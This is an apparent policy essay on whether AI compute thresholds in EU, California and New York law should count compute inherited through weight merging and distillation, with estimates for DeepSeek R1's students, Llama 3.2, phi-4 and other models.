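| How the developer combines models | What they would count |
|---|---|
| Averaging saved copies from one training run | The run, once |
| Averaging specialists that share a base | The base once, plus each specialist's extra training |
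| Joining separately trained models for text, images and so on | All of them |
| Starting a new model from several existing ones | The largest only |
| Keeping the models separate and choosing among their answers | No combined total |

Counting a shared base once is easy to defend, since every FLOP in the total took place. Erben and colleagues accept that this total can still overstate capability, because merging more models brings diminishing returns.

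They justify the largest-only rule differently, by comparing a model that starts from several others with an ensemble (the arrangement in the last row), which rarely does anything that none of its members could do. If the combination is only about as good as its best part, that part's compute is a fair guide. They admit that a developer could abuse the rule by "hiding" compute, combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no sign that this would become common and recommend the rule because it is practical.

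The two rules are hard to reconcile. A developer who averaged the weights of ten unrelated, equally large models would report ten times as much compute as one who built them into a mixture of experts. This conflict may rarely arise in practice, because *Branch and Consolidate* notes that merging works best on models that have stayed close to a common starting point.

Solar Open 2 shows why someone might want a more lenient rule for reused weights. Upstage copied 5.7 billion of its 250 billion parameters from an earlier model. In a test on a slightly smaller version, the copied weights let the model reach a given loss after 12.6 billion tokens instead of 21.5 billion. By the end of the comparison, this had saved about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Solar Open 2's pre-training compute, though the saving was still growing. On grounds of capability, it would be hard to justify adding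 the earlier model's entire training compute to Solar Open 2's total for that saving.

### Does their reasoning carry over to distillation?

A shared base counts once whether the developer combines the specialists by averaging their weights or by distilling them, because the developer trained it only once in either case.

The European Commission's guidelines don't specify whether a shared base counts once. They also treat weights and outputs differently, which has an odd result for *Branch and Consolidate*, where the student starts as a merged model and then learns from teachers by distillation. If those teachers are the specialists whose weights went into the merge, the developer would have to count their specialist training, but could leave it out by skipping the merge.

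The largest-only rule carries over less well. Upstage aims only to match its specialists, and deliberately left out the reward signal that might have let the student surpass them, so the best teacher for each skill is a reasonable guide to the student's ability at that skill. But Upstage also describes each specialist as neither balanced nor deployable alone. The student is broader than any of its teachers, and breadth is much of what makes a general-purpose model worth regulating. Some evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that several teachers can do more than help a student copy them quickly. In a kickstarting experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, an agent with several specialist teachers finished 42% above one trained from scratch.

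For unrelated teachers, the maximum looks better than the sum. Suppose a student learns from two general chatbots that took 3.8 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Counting each distinct run gives 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is correct as a record of compute. But the two chatbots probably learned much of the same material, so counting all of the second's compute overstates what it adds to the student. Under the sum, a student with ten unrelated teachers of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would pass 10^25, even though each teacher used only a fifth of that.

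A registry should list each distinct training run once. A legislature can then decide whether the threshold applies to the combined compute of those runs or to the largest total for any single teacher. The combined figure makes sense when the teachers are specialists that share a base model, and the largest total makes sense when they are unrelated.

If the regulator checks the teachers one by one, status inheritance is equivalent to taking the maximum of their compute, and it has the same weakness for hidden compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close enough to the EU threshold for this to matter. If each specialist took 1% extra compute, every teacher would be at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the student would inherit no status. Counting each distinct run once would put the student at 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

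## How does inherited compute pass down through generations of models?

Under additive inheritance, a model's inherited total is never lower than its teacher's, because each generation only adds compute. When the student becomes a teacher, it passes on everything it inherited.

### A chain of students

The table follows the 405-billion-parameter teacher through four generations. Each student learns from the previous model's probabilities at every token. Generation 1 is the 8-billion-parameter student from the worked example, and the later models are hypothetical.

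| Generation | Parameters | Training tokens | Own run + generation compute (FLOP) | Inherited total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10^25 | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 3.88 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3 billion | 100 billion | 3.4 × 10^21 | 3.88 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 3.88 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 100 million | 1 billion | 2.6 × 10^18 | 3.88 × 10^25 |

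The last model has about 1/4,000 as many parameters as the first teacher. Its own training run takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which one GPU could do in under half an hour at the speed Meta reported for training Behemoth. Its inherited total is about 65 million times larger. Status inheritance has the same effect if a student's status passes to its own students.

The formula does not account for capability lost in each generation. DeepSeek's smallest student reached only 26% of R1's coding score after a single generation, and further generations could lose more. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) instead measures descent by how closely a fine-tuned model resembles its ancestor. That score fell with every round of fine-tuning, although a signal was still detectable after several rounds.

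A legislature could write a similar reduction into the formula, for instance by counting only half of the teacher's total at each step. The generation 2 student would then have a total of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. But nobody has measured what the fraction should be, and one fraction would hardly suit both a close copy of a teacher and a student that only summarises text.

A chain can also cross a threshold that none of its models would cross alone. Suppose a developer trains each new flagship model with help from the previous one, and every run takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The third flagship would have an inherited total of at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Earlier runs matter much less when runs are growing. If each run is three times as large as the one before, all the earlier runs together add at most half of the newest run's compute (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 and so on). Additive inheritance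 is therefore hardest on developers who keep training models of the same size or smaller.

### Branching lineages

In a chain, where each model has one teacher, an ancestor's training compute reaches a later model by only one route. When a model has several teachers, the same compute can reach it by more than one route, and simple addition then counts the same training run more than once.

A developer might distil two students from a teacher trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, then train a third model on the outputs of both. If the students' own runs are small enough to ignore, each student inherits 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding these totals counts the teacher's run twice and gives the third model 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU threshold, although the only large training run in the family was below it.

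The error grows quickly if the pattern repeats. Suppose every generation after the teacher has two models, and from generation 2 onward each of them learns from both models in the generation before. A generation 1 model has one path back to the teacher. Each later model has two parents, so the number of paths doubles every time, and at generation *k* simple addition counts the teacher 2^(k−1) times. For a teacher trained with 10^24 FLOP, again ignoring the later runs:

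| Generation | Paths back to the teacher | Simple addition (FLOP) | Each distinct run once (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 8 | 128 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10^24 |

Generation 5 passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and generation 8 passes the threshold used in California and New York. With three models per generation, the teacher's compute would count 3^(k−1) times in generation k, and generation 4 would pass the EU threshold.

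Inherited compute can safely be added up only when the lineage is a tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a family of fine-tuned models as a tree in which every model except the original has exactly one parent, so there is only one path back to any ancestor. This definition fits repeated fine-tuning reasonably well, but it fails for distillation whenever a student has two related teachers or learns from a relative of the model whose weights it started with.

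### What the lineage record has to contain

Counting each distinct run once fixes the error, as it did for specialists that share a base model. But it requires developers to pass on a list of runs with each model, because totals alone don't show which runs two teachers share.

In the three-model example, T is the teacher's run and A, B and C are the later runs. The first student's list is T and A, the second's is T and B, and the third model's is T, A, B and C, with T appearing only once.

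Each entry needs an identifier, the compute used in its training run, and the identifiers of the models it started from or learned from. The identifier must refer to a checkpoint (one saved version of a model), because developers use the same name for several checkpoints. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, ran into this problem when they built ModSleuth, a system that traces a model's ancestry through public documents. A paper might give only the name "Olmo 3 32B" where the training code names a particular checkpoint. ModSleuth records such a reference in as much detail as the evidence supports, which is better than guessing the checkpoint.

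Excluding the student's own compute, the correct total is at least the largest of the teachers' totals and at most their sum. A regulator needs the lists only when the threshold falls between those two figures. For the third model in the example, the range is 7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator needs the lists to apply the EU threshold but not a threshold of 10^26.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

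DeepSeek seems to have trained its two best-known models of 2024 and 2025, V3 and R1, partly on each other's output. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek fine-tuned the V3 chat model partly on reasoning data derived from R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it trained R1 partly on text that V3 had written or cleaned up. If the recursive formula treats each name as a single model, it never finishes, because V3's total includes R1's, which includes V3's.

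Recording each checkpoint separately prevents circular inheritance, even when two models train each other. A model can only learn from a checkpoint that already exists, so tracing its inherited compute always leads to earlier checkpoints.

DeepSeek first pre-trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books. It then made V3 by fine-tuning V3-Base on data that included reasoning derived from "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". That model can't have been the finished R1, because DeepSeek needed V3 to make R1.

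DeepSeek took several more steps to produce the released R1. It trained R1-Zero from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, used it to generate solutions, and used V3 to make them readable. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the results and applied reinforcement learning. The resulting checkpoint generated about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, some with V3's help. Then, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, trained it on all 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

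| Checkpoint | Starting weights | Learned from the outputs of | Times simple addition counts V3-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | None | No deliberate teacher | 1 |
| Internal R1 | V3-Base (assumed) | Not disclosed | 1 |
| V3 | V3-Base | Internal R1 | 2 |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | None | 1 |
| R1 after its first reinforcement learning | V3-Base | R1-Zero, V3 | 4 |
| Released R1 | V3-Base | The checkpoint above, V3 | 7 |

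V3-Base has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Simple addition counts this run twice for V3, once through V3's own weights and once through the internal R1, for a total of 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It counts the run seven times for the released R1, for a total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than twice the EU threshold.

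Counting each of these runs once gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the internal R1 took as many GPU hours as the released one. Most of this is from pre-training V3-Base, which DeepSeek reports took 2.66 million GPU hours, compared with 147,000 for R1-Zero, the data and R1 together. R1-Zero alone took about 4% as many GPU hours as pre-training, much less than the one-fifth that Epoch AI estimated in FLOP.

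DeepSeek doesn't disclose which base model the internal R1 used. Even if it wasn't V3-Base, simple addition would still count V3-Base five times for the released R1 and put the released R1 over the EU threshold. The table leaves out an older model, V2.5, which wrote the answers to non-reasoning questions that V3 was trained on. Even if V2.5 had as many training tokens as V3, adding its pre-training would bring R1's correct total to only about 5.7 × 10^24.

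Casper and colleagues use V3 to illustrate the distillation loophole, but the compute it inherited from R1 may be small. They object that V3's widely quoted $6 million budget hides large costs by leaving out R1's compute. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, training R1 cost about $0.3 million on top of V3-Base, compared with $5.6 million for V3. If the internal R1 cost about the same and shared V3's base, including it would raise the budget by roughly 5%. Neither cost figure covers all of DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which may be a much larger omission.

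Recording each checkpoint separately also changes the lineage of R1's six small students. DeepSeek trained them on the same 800,000 examples as the released R1, and those examples came from the earlier checkpoint and V3. Under this method, the students are closer to siblings of the released R1 than descendants, and their lineage excludes its final reinforcement learning.

### How deep real lineages run

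The best data on model families cover reused weights. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They found 191,072 pairs in which one model was a fine-tuned version of another, 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 chains of four. Each fine-tuned model in these trees has only one parent, so these counts imply that about 21% of the fine-tuned models had a recorded grandparent and about 6% had a great-grandparent.

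Most recorded lineages are therefore short, but some are long. When Laufer and colleagues included other kinds of descent, such as merged models, they found a few models nearly 40 generations deep. A more ordinary family began with one of IBM's Granite models, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 children had children of their own.

These trees mostly miss distillation because they are built from labels that developers attach to their models, and those labels cover fine-tuning, adapters (small trainable additions to a frozen model), merging and quantization (storing parameters at lower precision). *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) built a similar network up to February 2026 and also gave priority to the base-model label. If a developer starts from one model and teaches it with another, the resulting student would appear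 under the first model, if at all.

Adhikesaven and colleagues traced outputs as well as weights, for four well-documented releases and their variants:

| Model | Ancestors found | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 465 | 5 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 409 | 8 |
| Olmo 3 Base | 181 | 4 |
| SmolLM3 Base | 78 | 3 |
| DR Tulu | 17 | 2 |

Eight steps span fewer than eight generations of models, because datasets also count as ancestors. The figures are minimums, since ModSleuth finds only what developers have disclosed. Of the verified links, 350 involved operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, and only 28 involved weights. Even if only a fraction of those 350 are distillation in the usual sense, a record of weights alone would miss most of one model's influence on another.

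Shared ancestors are also common, and so are the conditions in which simple addition fails. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct appeared 70 times as a generator, filter, rewriter or judge of data, and DeepSeek-R1 appeared 43 times.

One of these lineages extends DeepSeek's. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super partly on a mathematics dataset that R1's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student helped generate. That student learned from the intermediate R1 checkpoint, which had learned from R1-Zero. Nemotron 3 Super is therefore at least three rounds of distillation from R1-Zero, and under full inheritance its total would include V3-Base's training compute.

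### Where to stop

Without a stopping rule, a lineage record has to go back to the first model with no teacher. A legislature could limit the record in several ways. The table applies each limit to the 3-billion-parameter student in generation 2 of the chain and to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. The DeepSeek figures leave out V2.5 and assume that Qwen's base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the size DeepSeek gives for Qwen2.5's training corpus.

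| Rule | Generation 2 student (FLOP) | DeepSeek's Qwen student (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| No stop, each distinct run once | 3.9 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| One generation of teachers | 5.1 × 10^22 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Only teachers that supplied 1% of training tokens | 3.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Weights but not outputs | 3.4 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Time limit on the developer's own open releases | 3.9 × 10^25 if the teachers are closed | 3.8 × 10^24 |

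New York's original distillation clause covered only one generation, so it didn't reach a student of a student. This limit keeps the record short, but a developer can get around it by distilling the large teacher into an intermediate model, or relay, and then distilling the product from the relay. In the chain, training the 8-billion-parameter relay takes only about 2% as much compute as training the first teacher. A developer worried about losing capability could use a larger relay.

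Requiring a minimum amount of teacher data before a model inherits compute would spare developers who pick up another model's text by accident. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to V3-Base's pre-training, but noticed that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Without a minimum, V3-Base might inherit the training compute of those models.

Small amounts of data can have a large effect. R1's students learned from about 4.3 billion tokens of examples. Even if each student saw them three times, that is less than 0.1% of the 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen, so a 1% minimum would exempt one of the clearest cases of successful distillation. The s1 model improved sharply with only 1,000 examples. V3-Base may well have accidentally absorbed more text from OpenAI than s1 deliberately took from Gemini, so a minimum based on volume is unlikely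 to separate accidental from deliberate use. A test of whether the developer chose the teacher would work better.

In a lineage that Adhikesaven and colleagues describe, a Llama model rated web pages for educational value, its ratings trained a classifier, and the classifier selected mathematical pages for SmolLM3's training. Llama could influence SmolLM3 through that selection without contributing any text to its training data. I can see a case for calling Llama an ancestor, but not for adding its entire training compute to SmolLM3's total.

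The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train a model's starting weights, but not the compute used to train teachers whose outputs it learns from. For R1, they would count V3-Base once, because DeepSeek started from its weights, and ignore the training of every teacher along the way. A developer would not need a chain of intermediate models to avoid inheriting a teacher's compute, since distilling into fresh weights once is enough. That makes the rule easy to apply, but it amounts to rejecting full inheritance.

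Casper and colleagues suggest a time limit that would apply only to a developer's own open releases. They would exempt other developers' openly available resources at once, on the grounds that anyone can already use them. A developer's own open releases would still count if they came out within, for example, six months before work on the new model began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave its compute out of the final total. To stop two companies from using this loophole together, they would treat formal partners as one developer.

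For DeepSeek's Qwen student, this exemption excludes the compute from Qwen's pre-training, because another company had released the model openly, but still counts DeepSeek's own recent runs. It would also end Nemotron 3 Super's lineage at the Qwen student, whose weights NVIDIA could download. I think this is the most sensible of these stopping points, because the exemption depends on whether the developer gained anything that its competitors couldn't get for free.

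However, it does not affect a chain that stays inside one company. If none of the teachers is public, the 100-million-parameter model in generation 4 keeps its 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP indefinitely. Exempting that model requires a threshold for the student itself, such as the $5 million minimum in New York's original clause.

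## Would nearly every small model cross the thresholds?

A common objection to full inheritance is that nearly every small model would cross the legal thresholds, because so many developers now train on text from larger models. Whether that is true depends on the threshold and on what counts as teaching.

Most well-known small models already exceed the 10^23 FLOP threshold, even without counting any teacher's compute. Most small models with documented teachers would stay below 10^25 if regulators counted only the teachers that developers name, but most would exceed it if regulators counted every model that wrote any of the training text. Hardly any would cross 10^26 yet, but more will as developers train larger teachers.

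### Thirteen small models

The table tests the objection on real models, and all its figures are estimates. "Without teachers" covers the student's own run and the training of any weights it started from, which existing rules generally count already. "With teachers" adds the teachers' training compute and, where it can be estimated, their generation compute, counting each distinct run once.

| Model | Teachers counted | Without teachers (FLOP) | With teachers (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
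|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 7.9 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 8.9 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| DistilQwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5-72B | 5.4 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| R1's Qwen 1.5B student | R1 checkpoint, V3 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| R1's Qwen 7B student | R1 checkpoint, V3 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
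| R1's Llama 8B student | R1 checkpoint, V3 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 4.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| R1's Qwen 14B student | R1 checkpoint, V3 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| R1's Qwen 32B student | R1 checkpoint, V3 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| R1's Llama 70B student | R1 checkpoint, V3 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Too close to call | No |
| phi-4 (14B) | GPT-4o | 8.4 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
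| Gemma 3 4B | Not disclosed | 9.6 × 10^22 | Unknown | Almost certainly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Solar Open 2 (2026) | Twelve specialists | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (2026) | Muse Spark | Not published | Unknown | Almost certainly | Probably | Unknown |

With teacher compute included, only phi-4 is clearly above 10^25 FLOP. At 10^23 FLOP, inheritance changes the result only for DistilQwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 4B, because the other models exceed that threshold on their own compute.

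The sample is biased, though, because the developers who document their training well enough to appear in such a table are mostly large companies and serious laboratories. Thousands of hobby and research models sit below 10^23 FLOP, and inheriting the compute of a single large teacher would put any of them over both lower thresholds.

### The Llama 3.2 models

Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. It then trained them on up to 9 trillion tokens to match probabilities from the 8B and 70B models. Epoch AI estimates that training those two teachers took 7.2 × 10^23 and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If both teachers processed all 9 trillion tokens, generating the probabilities took another 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

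That leaves both students about 15% below the EU threshold. A third teacher could easily put them over it, and the obvious candidate is the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. When Meta released Llama 3.1, it said it had used this model to improve the post-training of the smaller models in the family. This doesn't establish that the model also supplied text for Llama 3.2, but if it did, each student's total would be about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

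Students of the 8B and 70B models could also inherit the 405-billion-parameter model's compute indirectly. They would if their teachers were chat models that had already learned from it, but not if the teachers were checkpoints saved before post-training.

### Why most of R1's students stay below 10^25

R1 is one of the most influential teachers, but its training used little compute by frontier standards. The DeepSeek training runs in its students' lineage total about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so a student needs roughly another 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP from other sources to reach the EU threshold.

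Almost none of that compute comes from the teaching itself. Three passes over R1's examples would take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train its starting weights. The two smallest Qwen students began as math versions of Qwen2.5. Those versions were trained on over a trillion further tokens, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025).

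The 70-billion-parameter student is the exception because its Llama weights took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding only V3-Base's pre-training brings the total to 9.6 × 10^24, and including DeepSeek's later runs brings it to 1.01 × 10^25. The two standard ways of measuring compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so nobody could say with confidence whether the model is above or below the 10^25 threshold.

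Counting another generation of teachers would also put the 32-billion-parameter student above 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, used the earlier Qwen2-72B to write some of Qwen2.5's training text. Qwen2-72B took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so adding it would raise the student's total from 7.3 × 10^24 to about 1.03 × 10^25. Most of R1's students therefore stay below 10^25 only if the count is limited to the teachers DeepSeek used directly and DeepSeek's own earlier runs.

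It also describes models from early 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, so a student with fresh weights would need only 3 × 10^23 more to cross 10^25. If DeepSeek repeated the R1 distillations with V4-Pro as teacher and the same starting models, the 7-billion-parameter student and everything larger would be above that threshold, counting only pre-training compute.

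### Teachers whose compute nobody has published

The result for phi-4 depends on GPT-4o's training compute, which Epoch AI estimated at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. The phi-4 figure also assumes about 10 trillion training tokens, but this hardly affects the total. Phi-4 would fall below the EU threshold only if the GPT-4o estimate were more than four times the true value.

An error of that size is unlikely but possible. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 7.9 × 10^24, and Llama 3 70B at 2.0 × 10^25 instead of 6.3 × 10^24. Under full inheritance, either error would wrongly put the teacher and all its students above the threshold.

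The compute Gemma 3 4B would inherit can't be estimated even roughly, because Google didn't name the teacher. Google trained the model by distillation on about 4 trillion tokens, and the student would cross 10^25 FLOP if the teacher's training and generation compute came to more than 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Google certainly had models that large, but it also had smaller ones that would have been good teachers for a 4-billion-parameter student.

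Muse Glimmer is the more likely of the two 2026 releases to cross the thresholds. Meta has not published Muse Spark's training compute, but it trained a model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and a 2026 flagship could well have used more. If Muse Spark used over 10^26 FLOP, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer would be above all three thresholds.

Solar Open 2's compute total stays low because its teachers are specialised copies of itself, so their shared pre-training counts only once. The model is small only in its active parameters, the count the compute formula uses. Its compute total again assumes 5% extra compute per specialist, and leaves out the training of the earlier model from which Upstage copied some weights.

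A company can say publicly that it trained a model without a larger teacher. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". Such statements are rare, and nothing currently requires developers to make them.

### What counts as teaching

Broadening the definition of teaching changes the count much more than correcting any single estimate. Here is how the same thirteen models fare at 10^25 FLOP:

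| What counts as teaching | Above | Unclear | Below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities only | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Probabilities or text, from teachers that the developer used directly | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| The same, if the teacher supplied at least 1% of training tokens | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Any text a model wrote, including stray web pages | 8 | 5 | 0 |

A rule that counted teacher compute only when a student trains on the teacher's output probabilities would answer the objection that nearly every small model would cross the thresholds, but only by leaving out most distillation. It would miss phi-4 and all six of R1's students, since Microsoft and DeepSeek trained them on text. It would still apply to DistilQwen2.5, whose smallest version has half a billion parameters.

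If text from teachers that the developer used directly counts, phi-4 crosses the threshold and R1's largest student is right at it. Requiring that text to make up at least 1% of training tokens would exclude the student, because R1's examples were less than 0.1% of the text it was trained on. Phi-4 would still be included. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training.

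A minimum based on compute would give much the same result. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if those operations together use less than 20% of total training compute. This figure gives a sense of scale, though they did not design it for deciding which models inherit a teacher's training. Generating the examples that DeepSeek kept took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 32-billion-parameter student's total compute excluding teachers. Phi-4 would be right at the 20% line and could fall on either side, depending on whether the "budget" in Epoch AI's figure includes generation.

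The objection is correct for the last row of the table. If GPT-4 wrote any of the OpenAI answers among V3-Base's web pages, its estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would pass to V3-Base, then to R1, then to all six students. The five models marked "unclear" would probably inherit it too, since their developers also train on recent web pages or build on models that did.

Deliberate use of public datasets can have the same effect. *DistilQwen2.5* (2025) describes models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and teachers chosen from three larger Qwen2.5 models. The smallest student's total is 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP if Qwen2.5-72B is its only teacher, and about 1.3 × 10^25 if it has all three. Its training data also drew on OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection generated largely by GPT-4. Counting GPT-4 as well as Qwen2.5-72B gives about 2.9 × 10^25, even though Alibaba may never have prompted GPT-4 for this project.

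Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives a more awkward example. A developer uses a GPT model to write some training data for a small tool that converts PDFs to clean text. The tool then processes a huge number of documents, and another model learns from the results. People wrote those documents, but GPT influenced how the tool extracted the text. A regulator could reasonably count GPT's training compute toward the final model or leave it out, and the choice might change that model's total by more than 10^25 FLOP.

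### How common is training on a stronger model's text?

There are no good figures for the share of current models that learned from a stronger one, but the available evidence suggests it is large. Interconnects calls distillation an industry standard and says most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent.

Its examples include some of the most open projects in the field. NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and Ai2's Olmo models from a mix of open and closed models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled from OpenAI, he first replied that AI companies generally distill other AI companies, then said "Partly" when pressed for a yes.

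This doesn't give a percentage, and "to some extent" could mean a few hundred examples. But it makes the broadest definition look unworkable. If most developers have used at least some text from a frontier model, a rule with no minimum amount would turn the 10^25 FLOP threshold into a test of whether a developer had done ordinary post-training.

### How many models are above the thresholds now?

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It found another 22 that are probably below that threshold but could be above it. Two models on the list are above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI separately gives a third model, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

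These are minimum counts, and they are already dated. The 33 models stop at around the middle of 2025, and developers have published much less about the training of newer ones. Forecasts give a better idea of where the totals may be heading:

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25–2,007 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103–306 |
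| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10–80) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 (61–528) |

The count of 33 falls near the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues published, but this barely tests their forecast because the range spans a factor of 80 and covers three different dates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) started from about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, and its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81, respectively. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, almost as many as Epoch's other list has above 10^25.

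None of these forecasts allows for inheritance. Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning both used a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. Epoch AI also counts training runs instead of released versions, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model. Full inheritance would add many of the models that these methods leave out.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the total could grow. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 33 were above 10^25, which leaves 291 in between.

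| Share of the 291 with a teacher above 10^25 | Models above 10^25 under full inheritance |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| 10% | 62 |
| 50% | About 180 |
| All | 324 |

Even a 10% share would nearly double the number of regulated models, and the table excludes models below 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues thought the count was already too high without inheritance. They recommended using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. A legislature that adopted full inheritance at 10^25 FLOP would instead regulate more models.

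Raising the threshold would only temporarily reduce the number of small models that cross it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer whose teacher used 10^25 FLOP would have one that used 10^26 about 17 months later. The new teacher's students would inherit that compute and cross the higher threshold, however small they are.

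A threshold that rises with the frontier avoids this growth for ordinary training runs. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models a year would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. But if students inherited their teachers' compute, every student of those models would count too.

### More models, but how many more providers?

The number of models is a poor measure of the burden on industry, because one provider can have many models. The 33 models that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 FLOP came from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If each of the twelve released five students, full inheritance would add 60 models but no new providers. The EU might count fewer than 60, since the Commission's guidelines may treat some of a provider's distilled variants as versions of one model.

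Several students in the thirteen-model table fit this pattern. Meta and Google already had models above the threshold, so capturing Llama 3.2, Muse Glimmer or Gemma 3 would give them more models to assess without bringing in another company. Phi-4, however, would have added Microsoft to Epoch AI's list as a new provider because of a 14-billion-parameter model that learned from one of OpenAI's.

Most new providers would be companies and research groups that trained a student on the output of another organization's teacher. If 60 startups each trained one student on text from a frontier chatbot, they would again add 60 models, but the number of providers would rise from 12 to 72. Most of these startups would never have run a large training job or needed staff to handle the duties that come with one.

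European regulators already deal with more than those twelve developers. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests that August to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The requests concerned systemic risk, but the Commission did not publish the recipients' names, so it is unclear how many had a model above 10^25 FLOP.

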